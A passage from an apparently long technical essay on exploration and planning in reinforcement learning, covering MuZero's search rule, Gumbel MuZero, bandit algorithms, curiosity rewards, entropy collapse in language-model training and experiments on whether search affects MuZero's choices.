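At the published setting of c₁ = 1.25, for example, B scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.300 = 0.875. The search picks A when c₁ is 0.25, B when it is 1.25 and C when it is 4. The choice changes from A to B at about 0.68, and from B to C at about 2.

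The designers choose c₁, but the branch the search takes also depends on the visit counts and the values that simulations return. Suppose c₁ stays at 1.25 and each new simulation returns exactly the average that its action already had. The next four simulations then go to B, C, B and A, because every visit changes the counts. If the first of these simulations had returned 0.9, B's average would have risen from 0.50 to 0.60, and the second would have gone to B again instead of C.

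The number of simulations also controls exploration, because an unvisited action's bonus takes time to grow. Suppose one action has a prior of 0.9, an average of 0.60 and nearly all the visits, while a second has a prior of 0.01 and no visits. MuZero starts an untried action's Q at 0. If that value is still 0 after rescaling, the search would need more than 2,000 simulations before it tried the second action, so a search of 50 or 800 would never try it. MuZero also trains its policy network to match the search's visit counts, so an action that the search doesn't visit is likely to get an even lower prior next time.

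### Noise at the root and temperature

To break this circle, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the tree, the position where it will make its next real move. MuZero does the same in board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the first paper on AlphaZero, draws the noise from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter α makes the shares more unequal. AlphaZero used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. In Go, most of the noise therefore falls on a small fraction of the 362 possible actions, and these actions differ from search to search.

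In the three-action example, suppose noise makes up a quarter of each new prior and happens to give A, B and C shares of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. C's prior rises from 0.2 to 0.375. At c₁ = 1.25, its score rises from 0.80 to 1.24, and the search picks C instead of B. Noise could also help the untried action whose prior is 0.01. If it raised that prior to 0.06, the action would catch up after about 90 simulations, well within a budget of 800. But the noise doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about, so it may equally lead the search to a hopeless move.

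MuZero picks its real move at random according to the visit counts, and a temperature T sets how strongly the probabilities favour the most visited action:

p(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/T)

With visits of 12, 3 and 1, A's chance at T = 1 is 12/16, or 75%. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the counts, which gives 144/(144 + 9 + 1), or about 94%. At T = 0.25 it raises them to the fourth power, which gives 20,736/20,818, or 99.6%. C's chance falls from one in 16 at T = 1 to about one in 20,000 at T = 0.25.

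For Atari, MuZero used T = 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the last 250,000. The agent tried its second and third choices fairly often while its networks were poor, and rarely once they were good. In board games, MuZero sampled this way only for the first moves of each training game. In games played to measure its strength, AlphaZero always chose the most visited move.

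### Other ways to choose what to search

pUCT adapts a rule for a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and wants to lose as little as possible over a whole evening. In a search, a bad simulated move costs only time, and only the final choice matters. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, redesigned AlphaZero's and MuZero's search around this difference. They also wanted a guarantee that the search would not choose worse, on average, than the policy network alone. Root noise can break such a guarantee, because it may disturb a policy that was already perfect.

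Searching only the most likely actions can also make an agent do worse than it would without search. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. An agent that picks at random according to the priors gets 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to examine the two most likely actions, then takes the better one, always gets 0 because it never considers the third.

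Their method, Gumbel MuZero, gives each action a random number g from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It adds g to the logarithm of the action's prior and keeps the actions with the highest sums. This amounts to drawing several different actions at random according to the priors. The search then examines these candidates and chooses the one with the highest

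g(a) + log P(a) + (50 + N_max) · c_scale · Q(a)

where N_max is the visit count of the most visited action and c_scale was 1 for board games and 0.1 for Atari. Without the last term, the winner would simply be a random draw from the policy network. The last term can only replace that draw with an action of equal or higher Q, so the search cannot make the average choice worse as long as the Q values are correct. In the example with two simulations, the valuable third action is among the two candidates 49% of the time, and the agent then almost always picks it. Its average rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

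With a larger budget, Gumbel MuZero eliminates candidates in rounds. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations each. Every candidate gets about three simulations in the first round, and then the search drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six each, the next four about 12, and the last two about 25. The agent then plays the one that remains instead of sampling from the visit counts, as *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains.

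On a nine-by-nine Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move in training, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full-sized board, with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero. The new rule therefore matters most when simulations are scarce. Other randomness still helped, since both programs learned better on the small board when they sometimes sampled training moves in proportion to the visit counts.

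Danihelka and colleagues built on *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), which interprets the visit counts as an approximate compromise between choosing actions with high values and staying close to the prior. The approximation is crude when there are few visits. With 16 visits, for example, the counts can represent probabilities only in sixteenths. A version that calculated the compromise directly did consistently better than MuZero, even though the researchers had tuned the shared settings for MuZero.

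In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the Gumbel formula. The formula uses the largest visit count to set how much weight every action's value gets. In the earlier example, C's average rests on one visit and A's on 12, yet both get the same weight. Oren and colleagues instead made the weight depend on each action's own visits. On nine-by-nine Go, the change added 108 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win about 65% of games against the unchanged program. With an extra network output that predicts a value for each separate action, the lead grew to 277 points, or about 83% of games. Adding the same output to the unchanged program made it weaker, probably because it had no way to discount its less reliable predictions.

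Language models have also found better search rules. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures success by exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the program. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of the card game, a discovered rule reached an exploitability of 1.41 with 100 simulations, lower than the 1.52 that standard pUCT reached with 1,000. In Kuhn poker, which is simpler still, the discovered rule needed 50 simulations to beat pUCT with 1,000. In Liar's Dice, the two had about the same exploitability with 1,000 simulations each.

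Robots raise a further difficulty because each joint can move by any amount, but a search can test only a few combinations. Many systems draw candidates from a bell curve and then train the curve towards the best one. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that this training tends to widen the curve when the best candidate lies far from its centre, which makes the robot's movements more random even though nobody has changed an exploration setting. The paper's method divides each joint's range into steps and uses Gumbel noise to pick candidates. It searches several times from the same state, each time keeping the best candidate and drawing new ones to compare with it. On two standard sets of simulated robot tasks, it achieved the best combined results and smoother movements.

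### Deciding how long to search

A fixed budget gives an obvious move as much search as a difficult one. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, found that in more than half of positions in Go and its relative NoGo, two minutes of search did not change the network's first choice of move. They trained a system to predict how uncertain the current result was and to stop searching when the uncertainty was low enough. Their NoGo program ran 2.5 times faster and won about as often.

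When should a search stop, ideally? Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, values a simulation by how much it can be expected to improve the final choice:

value of a simulation = E[highest estimate afterwards] − highest estimate now

E stands for the average over the results that the simulation might return. If time is valuable, the search should continue only while some further computation is worth more than the time it takes. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the agent will take the action with the highest average and every simulation returns a value between 0 and 1. One more simulation through B or C could change the choice only if it returned more than 0.9. One more through A could not change the choice, since even a 0 would leave A's average at 0.55.

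This calculation looks only one simulation ahead, so it can miss cases where several simulations together would change a choice that none could change alone. Taking all later simulations into account is usually too difficult, so practical programs use approximations. Tuisov shows that UCT, an older relative of pUCT, is one such approximation. It considers each state in the tree separately and rates rarely visited actions optimistically, without checking whether a better estimate could affect the move at the root. Tuisov also proves that the most informative computation can be almost worthless, because it may resolve a large uncertainty that hardly affects the decision.

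Other systems use simpler signs that a decision is still unsettled. In games with hidden cards, a program can guess several complete deals and search a separate tree for each. One of the policies tested in *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026) divides the visits to each tree's second most visited move by the visits to its most visited move, and sends simulations to the tree with the highest ratio. Visits of 12 and 3 give 0.25, so a tree whose top two moves had closer visit counts would get simulations first. The planner in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) stops searching once it has found enough different ways to return an electricity network to a safe state. It needed fewer simulations as training improved its policy prior.

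Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied games that keep running while the player decides. They trained a small network, called a gate, to choose how long an AlphaZero-style planner should search. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate sets the search to last one to four frames, with 32 simulations per frame. Until the search finishes, the agent acts on its policy network alone.

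The gate did better than every fixed search time in all five games tested. In Tetris it scored 45.6 against 27.6 for the best fixed time, and in Pac-Man 2,370 against 2,149. In the three games without a clock, every frame received 32 simulations regardless of the gate's output, so the improvement came from using them at better moments, not from more computation.

The gate's choices mostly made sense. In Tetris, it reacted at once on nearly empty boards and searched longer on crowded ones, where a badly placed piece does more harm. In Snake, it searched for three frames 13.5% of the time just after the snake had eaten and grown, up from 3.2%. But in Pac-Man, it searched least when a ghost was close and a mistake was most dangerous, presumably because a good move that arrives three frames late may be useless. The planner had a perfect simulator of each game, so these results do not show how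 well a gate would work with a learned model, whose errors more search might not fix.

### Searching a model and exploring the world

pUCT's bonus for rarely visited actions resembles the directed exploration of a diner who tries the restaurants they know least about. But N counts simulated visits in the current search, not real experience. An action may have N = 1 although the agent has taken it thousands of times in real games, or N = 400 although it has never taken it.

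The discoveries a search can make depend on where its model came from. AlphaZero searches with the true rules of chess, so it can find a real forced checkmate that nobody has seen before. MuZero searches with learned predictions, so it can find only what follows from them. Running more simulations cannot correct a mistake in the model, such as the one in which the cube seemed to attach itself to RP1's robot arm, because simulations don't interact with the real environment.

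MuZero's result on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge probably illustrates this limit. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a rolling skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. A human tester scored 4,753 and the model-free R2D2 scored 2,061, but MuZero scored 0. If an agent never reaches the first reward in training, its stored games contain no rewards, and nothing in them teaches its model to predict any. A search using that model then finds no promising moves, however high c₁ is.

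The agent gets new information about the game only by acting in the real game. Temperature affects this directly because it sometimes makes the agent take an action that the search did not favour, and the result goes into the stored games. Root noise and c₁ affect it only indirectly, by changing the visit counts from which the agent chooses. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) goes further and has a MuZero-style agent deliberately play moves in training that it does not consider good, so that its model can learn what follows from them. This improved the agent's decisions in tic-tac-toe, the only game tested.

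## Exploring the environment: random trial and the search for information

When an agent tries an action in the real environment, it gives up at least the chance to do something better at that moment. Researchers study this loss with multi-armed bandits, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A player faces several machines, each of which pays out with an unknown probability, and picks one for each play. The plays don't change the machines, so the player only has to decide when to use what they already know and when to find out more.

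Suppose the player knows from long experience that machine A pays one coin with probability 0.6. Machine B is new. It is equally likely to be a good machine, which pays with probability 0.8, or a bad one, which pays with probability 0.2, so its expected payout is 0.5. With one play left, the player should choose A. With ten plays left, A alone would bring 6 coins on average, but the player should try B first. If B pays, the probability that it is the good machine rises to 0.8 and its expected payout to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the player stays with it. If B does not pay, its expected payout falls to 0.32 and the player goes back to A. Both results are equally likely, so the ten plays bring on average

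0.5 + 9 × (0.68 + 0.60) / 2 = 6.26 coins.

Trying B costs 0.1 coins on average and gains 0.04 coins on every later play, so it is worth doing only if at least four plays remain.

This player meets the working test for exploring, because they try B for what they may learn from the result, and the result changes what they do next. But with more machines and more possible payout rates, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so engineers use simpler rules. They usually compare these rules by regret, which is the difference between the expected payout of the best machine and that of the machine the rule picked, added up over all plays.

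### Random rules and rules that follow uncertainty

Now suppose a player starts out knowing nothing about either machine. So far A has paid out on 12 of 20 plays and B on 2 of 4, which gives averages of 0.60 and 0.50. A greedy rule always plays the machine with the best average, so it plays A and learns nothing more about B.

The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy, which picks a machine at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average. With ε = 0.1 and two machines, B gets 5% of the plays. Because ε stays the same, the rule wastes plays at the same rate forever.

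An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. Entropy measures the spread:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a)

The entropy H is 0.69 for two equally likely actions, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0 when one action is certain. Training then maximises the expected reward plus α times H. In a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α), where Q(a) is its average reward so far. B gets 27% of the plays if α is 0.1, but under 1% if α is 0.02.

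The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, plays the machine with the highest

Q(a) + C · √(log t / N(a))

where t is the number of plays so far and N(a) is how many of them went to machine a. The sum is an optimistic guess at what the machine might pay. Unlike the counts in MuZero's search rule, N here counts real plays. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.95, so the rule plays B. If C were below about 0.2, it would play A. A neglected machine's bonus slowly grows again with log t, so the rule never gives up on a machine for good.

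Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each machine's payout rate. Before each play, it draws a random rate from every distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. If all rates were equally likely at the start, the distributions for A and B are now Beta(13, 9) and Beta(3, 3), where the numbers are each machine's wins plus one and losses plus one. B's distribution is much wider, and its draw is higher than A's 35% of the time.

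The table shows how likely a player using each rule is to play B next, and how that probability changes if the player has a hundred times as much evidence with the same averages.

| Rule | Setting | Chance of B after 24 plays | Chance of B after 2,400 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy bonus | α = 0.1 | 27% | 27% |
| Upper confidence bound | C = 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
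| Thompson sampling | none | 35% | 0.01% |

Epsilon-greedy and the entropy bonus treat B the same way whether the player has tried it four times or 400. Their random plays produce information that the agent may learn from, but the rules don't choose those plays to get information, so they fail the working test. UCB and Thompson sampling play B because its payout rate is uncertain, and stop when the uncertainty is gone.

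Even so, neither UCB's choice nor Thompson sampling's depends on whether the player can still use the information. With C = 0.5, UCB would play B on the last play of the evening, when learning more can no longer help. These rules seem to explore, but in a narrower sense than the player with ten plays left, who tries B only because enough plays remain to benefit from what it reveals.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran four of these rules, with the settings in the table, on 64 games of 300 plays with five machines each. In 25% of the games, the greedy rule never played the best machine again after the first 50 plays. That happened in 3% of UCB's games and in none with epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling. But epsilon-greedy earned the least per play, 0.90 compared with 1.01 for the greedy rule, 1.00 for Thompson sampling and 1.04 for UCB. Its random trials kept it from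 getting stuck, but they reduced its average earnings more than getting stuck reduced the greedy rule's.

Another approach puts a value on the information itself. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe agents that favour plans with a high sum of two terms:

E[log P(o)] + E[D_KL(P(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | a))]

The first term is high if the plan is likely to lead to observations o that the agent prefers, so it serves as the reward. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much the observations are expected to change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state s of the world. In the opening example, one play of B changes the probability that it is the good machine from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, a gain of 0.28 bits. One play of A provides no information, because the player already knows its rate.

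A system that computed this second term and acted on it would be seeking information in the ordinary sense. But Da Costa and colleagues mainly claim that a very wide class of agents behaves as if it followed such a formula, and they explicitly set aside the agents' internal representations. Therefore, even if the formula fits an animal's behaviour well, this does not show that the animal computes information gain.

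### Curiosity rewards and the noisy television

UCB needs a count for every option, which is of little use in a video game where the same screen may never appear twice. Designers of game-playing agents often add a reward for surprise instead. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ(xₜ₊₁) is a compact code for the next screen and f is a network that predicts this code from the current screen and action. The error is usually large in unfamiliar places and shrinks as the network learns them, so the agent has a reason to move on.

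Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They withheld the score and the signal that a game had ended. With one kind of code, the agents still outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each gap makes the pattern harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and keep hitting bricks. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents did well partly because designers lay out games so that a curious player makes progress. In a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

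An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise, a well-known problem. Suppose a maze contains a television that shows a new random image whenever the agent presses a button. Each pixel is black or white with equal probability, so the best possible prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. A new corridor may also start with an error of 0.25, but after some visits it falls to, say, 0.01. The television then gives 25 times as much reward as the corridor, and its reward never falls. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on extra rewards in reinforcement learning, explains the problem in terms of the value of information, which watching the screen never increases even though the prediction error stays at its highest. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a three-dimensional maze with a television under the agent's control.

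*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the method, its flaw and the first remedy to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The remedy is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. In the example above, the agent would earn a total of 0.24 from the corridor and nothing from the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revives this idea as learning progress monitoring, and still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

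Other remedies work only in some environments. An agent can ignore whatever its actions do not affect, which deals with a television that changes by itself but not with one the agent can operate by remote control. It can also count its visits to each situation, which works in small grids but not where situations rarely recur.

We would not say that a person who stares at static all day is investigating anything, however unpredictable the static is. An agent in front of the noisy television fails the working test for the same reason, since it has nothing to learn there and never acts differently afterwards. The same agent with the same reward passes in the corridor, at least roughly. A reward for learning progress distinguishes the two cases much better than a reward for surprise.

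### How language models lose variety in training

The same choice between the familiar and the new arises in training language models. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the probability of each possible next token. To train a model on mathematics or programming, developers have it write several solutions to a problem, check the final answers automatically, and make the tokens in successful solutions more likely. This training can reinforce only solutions the model has produced, so a model that always writes the same solution has nothing new to learn from.

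Most of the variety in a language model's answers comes from sampling temperature, which adjusts token probabilities in the same way that it adjusts MuZero's visit counts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) argues against a fixed temperature because a model tends to become more certain as its answer gets longer. In an experiment with a Llama model from DeepSeek, majority votes were more accurate when the model branched into several continuations early in its answer than when it branched late.

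Training tends to destroy this variety, which researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

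R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches b − a, the highest value on the curve.

Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Training makes the tokens in successful solutions more likely, which narrows the distribution if a token was already likely and widens it if the token was rare. Most of the tokens that succeed are ones the model already favours, so the distribution narrows overall. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a typical case, in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

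An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but a fixed bonus is hard to set correctly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite failure, an "entropy explosion" that makes the policy unstable. One reason, according to *PAEC* (2026), is that a language model chooses from an enormous vocabulary, and a bonus that applies everywhere also raises the probability of tokens that make no sense in context.

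Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, switched the bonus on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained this way, kept improving on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and overtook the same model trained without the bonus. So a model can improve without losing its variety. The curve that Cui and colleagues found describes training without such measures, so this result does not refute it.

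Training usually stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase exceeds 20% in one round. For a token with a probability of 1%, that is only 0.2 percentage points, so promising rare tokens gain probability slowly. Jin and colleagues kept entropy from collapsing with a smaller change, raising this limit to 28%. Cui and colleagues instead restrained the updates that narrow the distribution most. verl's *Recipe*, a guide for users of a training library, reports an average improvement of 2.0% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% for one with 32 billion.

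Most of these methods preserve random variety, which helps training but, like epsilon-greedy, fails the working test. The variety is uneven. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where models check or correct their own work. Some methods also direct the search. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a UCB-style bonus for final answers that have rarely come up, which encourages the model to try answers because they are new.

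### Language models in bandit tasks

Bandit tasks directly test whether a trained model explores when given a new problem, which cannot be inferred from variety during training. The researcher describes a set of slot machines in words, lists the results so far, and asks the model for its next choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so it has to work from the text it is given.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had models give arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B each played 30 games of 50 rounds. In most games the model settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm usually came to favour the better helper.

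Choosing the worse helper every time would mean only five fewer correct answers on average. Telling 60% from 50% with much confidence would take about 200 trials of each helper, so nobody could expect a model to be sure after 50 rounds. The more informative result is that the models stopped checking when they had so little evidence.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used three options that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once would show which was best. They then changed only the options' names. The table gives regret on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). UCB had a regret of 0.15.

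| Model | Names are random strings | Best option named "Lowest", worst named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Two of the three models did about as well as UCB when the options had meaningless names. When the names were misleading, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the worst option. Their mistake was not using one turn to check. Relying on names is often sensible, since a field called "Arid Desert" probably does yield less than one called "Productive Grassland". All three models explored more when the prompt warned them about the names and told them to explore. Models also explored more when payouts were negative than when they were positive, although the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but the differences for Qwen and OLMo are too large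 to be due to chance.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that models often commit early to a worse option unless the prompt asks them to explore. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that letting models reason before they answer increased directed exploration. Reasoning brought models up to the human level when payouts stayed fixed, but not when payouts drifted and the player had to keep rechecking them.

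Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on bandit problems, rewarding it whenever its choice matched UCB's. It then played the best machine 86% of the time, compared with 81% for UCB and 63% for the untrained model. But in 9% of games the trained model never played the best machine in the second half, compared with 5% for UCB and 0% for the untrained model.

A likely cause is that the model changed the bonus formula. In 98% of its written explanations, it used C · √(log(N + 1) / N), which depends only on how often it has played a given machine. With C = 0.5, a machine the model has tried four times keeps a bonus of 0.32 however long it goes unplayed, whereas the real UCB bonus would slowly grow. A few unlucky plays can therefore rule out a good machine permanently. Average regret would not have revealed this, because the trained model's average was excellent.

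Bandits leave out much of ordinary inquiry, such as designing an experiment. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had models choose which variables to change in order to test a hypothesis. Guidance on how to explore made them work more systematically and reduced trials that changed several variables at once. Models repeated old observations in only about 3% of trials.

Language models can do directed exploration, but many do so only when prompted to. The models in these studies are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may explore more readily.

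### Whether a system explores if an engineer set the rate

Some robot lawnmowers turn by a random angle whenever they hit a fence. They eventually cover the whole garden, but it would be odd to say that they are exploring it, because an engineer knew that random turns would cover the ground and built them in. A critic can say the same of every rule in this section and attribute the exploring to the engineer who chose ε, α or C, since the system would never try anything new without that choice.

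One reply is that animals do not choose their curiosity either. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, note that exploration is found throughout the animal world. A young rat investigates a new cage partly because of tendencies it inherited, and we still say that the rat explores. A tendency can therefore come from outside and still be the animal's own, but not every built-in tendency to vary counts as exploring. An inherited random twitch, for example, would be no more exploratory than the mower's turns.

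Another reply is that the engineer who chooses a fixed setting does not thereby determine the agent's choices. With C = 0.5, UCB plays machine B after four tries but stops playing it after 400, and the engineer who set C knew nothing about either machine. This reply is good for UCB and Thompson sampling but weak for epsilon-greedy, which ignores everything the agent has learned when deciding whether to try something at random.

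The third reply points to agents that adjust or learn their own exploration. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built a game-playing agent that maximises

r_game + β · r_novelty

The novelty reward is high for situations that are new in the current game or rare over the agent's whole training. Agent57 learns 32 policies with different discount factors and different values of β, which range from strong novelty-seeking to none. Before each game, a bandit rule picks one of the policies, mostly based on their recent scores. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero had scored zero. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that needed far less experience.

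Agent57 sets its own level of curiosity, but only within limits that people chose. Badia and colleagues fixed the 32 policies, the 160-game window over which the bandit rule compares their scores, and the 50% chance that the rule picks a policy at random.

Other systems learn how to explore during training. DeepMind's AdA, from 2023, practised on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It had several attempts at each task, so it could use what it found out in an early attempt in a later one. After training, it could work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, using its memory without changing its weights. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied it to language models, which otherwise tend to learn one fixed way of acting. In *MAGE* (2026), a model writes a reflection after each attempt and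 reads it before the next. Its training reward comes from the final attempt, so it isn't penalised for an early failure that teaches it something useful. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reflections to train agents that search for information.

Rentschler and Roberts asked whether exploration can arise without a bonus for it. They trained a small Llama model to estimate the value of each action from its record of past play, and had it always take the action with the highest estimate. In a bandit with three machines, which stayed the same for 30 rounds on average before new ones replaced them, the agent scored 0.70 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Thompson sampling scored 0.61 and epsilon-greedy 0.50. When the machines changed after every round, or when the agent's memory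 was limited to 32 tokens, its score fell to about zero.

The scores do not quite establish Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that exploration vanishes when it has no use. Thompson sampling, which has exploration built in, also saw its score fall to about zero when the bandit's machines kept changing, because no strategy can profit from information that is out of date. A grid with hidden holes and a goal provided a better test. An agent trained to count rewards from later rounds scored 0.67, while one trained to count only the current round's rewards scored 0.41. The difference suggests that some of the first agent's early moves were worth making only for what they revealed. In the bandit, however, both kinds of agent explored about equally well, so foresight cannot fully explain their exploration.

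This experiment also relied on random trial. All the training data came from random actions, and each test began with random actions already in the agent's memory. The agent learned when to seek information, but it learned this from undirected exploration.

Exploring can't require a system to have set all of its own tendencies, because then no person would ever have explored anything. A critic can always ask who set the setting at the next level up, such as the window in Agent57, the range of tasks for AdA or the reward in *MAGE*, but the same endless questioning applies to people. Someone may decide to be more adventurous about restaurants, but they did not choose the disposition that led to that decision.

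The philosopher David Barack offers a more useful criterion. In an abstract for the *Agential Capacities in Context Workshop* (2026), he argues that inquirers exercise agency in deciding what to inquire into, which step to take next, and when to stop or change direction. He treats controlling these steps in response to reasons as sufficient for agency in inquiry, but not necessary. UCB has a little of this control because the evidence determines when it leaves a machine, but it cannot decide that a different question matters more. A language agent that reads its notes, sees that it has not tried one approach and tries it next comes considerably closer to this control, provided the notes actually guide the choice.

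The lawnmower does not count as exploring, because it would make the same turns in a garden it had already covered a hundred times. It does not matter that an engineer set its turning angle. Epsilon-greedy, entropy bonuses and sampling temperature do not count as exploration for the same reason, and still would not if the agent had picked the numbers itself. UCB and Thompson sampling do explore, though without regard to whether the information will ever be useful. Agents trained over repeated attempts can go further and accept a worse result now to do better later, as the player with ten plays left did.

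## How much the simulation contributes to the choice

A driver may leave the navigation system on during the daily trip home and never look at it. It computes routes the whole way, but the driver takes the usual roads. To find out whether the system affects the route, we would have to switch it off and see whether the driver takes a different one.

An agent with a world model may not rely on it to choose actions. MuZero, for example, simulates dozens or hundreds of futures before each move, but its policy network could choose a move without them. A system passes the working test for planning only if it acts as it does because of what it predicted, so running simulations isn't enough. Researchers have therefore removed or weakened the simulation to see how this affects the agent's performance.

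### Removing the search from MuZero

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a third was Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pacman with a new maze in every game. They chose two more, Sokoban and nine-by-nine Go, because people think these games demand planning. The other three tasks were to swing a jointed pendulum upright (Acrobot), make a cheetah run and make a humanoid figure stand up.

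MuZero uses its search to choose moves during training, to supply the policy network's targets, and to choose moves after training. The moves it makes during training determine which situations it learns from. Hamrick and colleagues switched each use on and off separately. They replaced the search's moves with moves sampled from the policy network's probabilities, and the full search's targets with targets from a search one step deep.

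The version with only one-step lookahead had a median score of 46.7, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100. The table shows the result of using full search during training but not afterwards.

| Task | Search for both targets and training moves | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
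| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| Median | 90.3 | 68.5 | 66.7 |

In most tasks, an agent that had trained with search did nearly as well without it. The clear exceptions were Go and Acrobot. Without search, the Go agent's win rate against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203.

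Sokoban is closer to these exceptions than its score of 88.1 suggests. Full MuZero solved 97% of levels and the policy network alone solved 85%, so the policy network failed five times as often. Some of these failures may have been due to chance, since the agent drew its moves at random and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

These scores do not show how often the search changed a move. If the search compares several moves and picks the one the policy network already favoured, removing it leaves the move unchanged, even though the comparison took place. A small loss therefore shows that the agent could play almost as well without the search, but not that the search never affected its choices.

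### Shallow trees and unguided search

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how deep the search tree could grow during training, then tested the policy network alone. Trees only two actions deep gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees helped in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse. In every task except Go, it made no difference whether the search used MuZero's selection formula throughout the tree or used it only for the first action and sampled later actions from the policy network.

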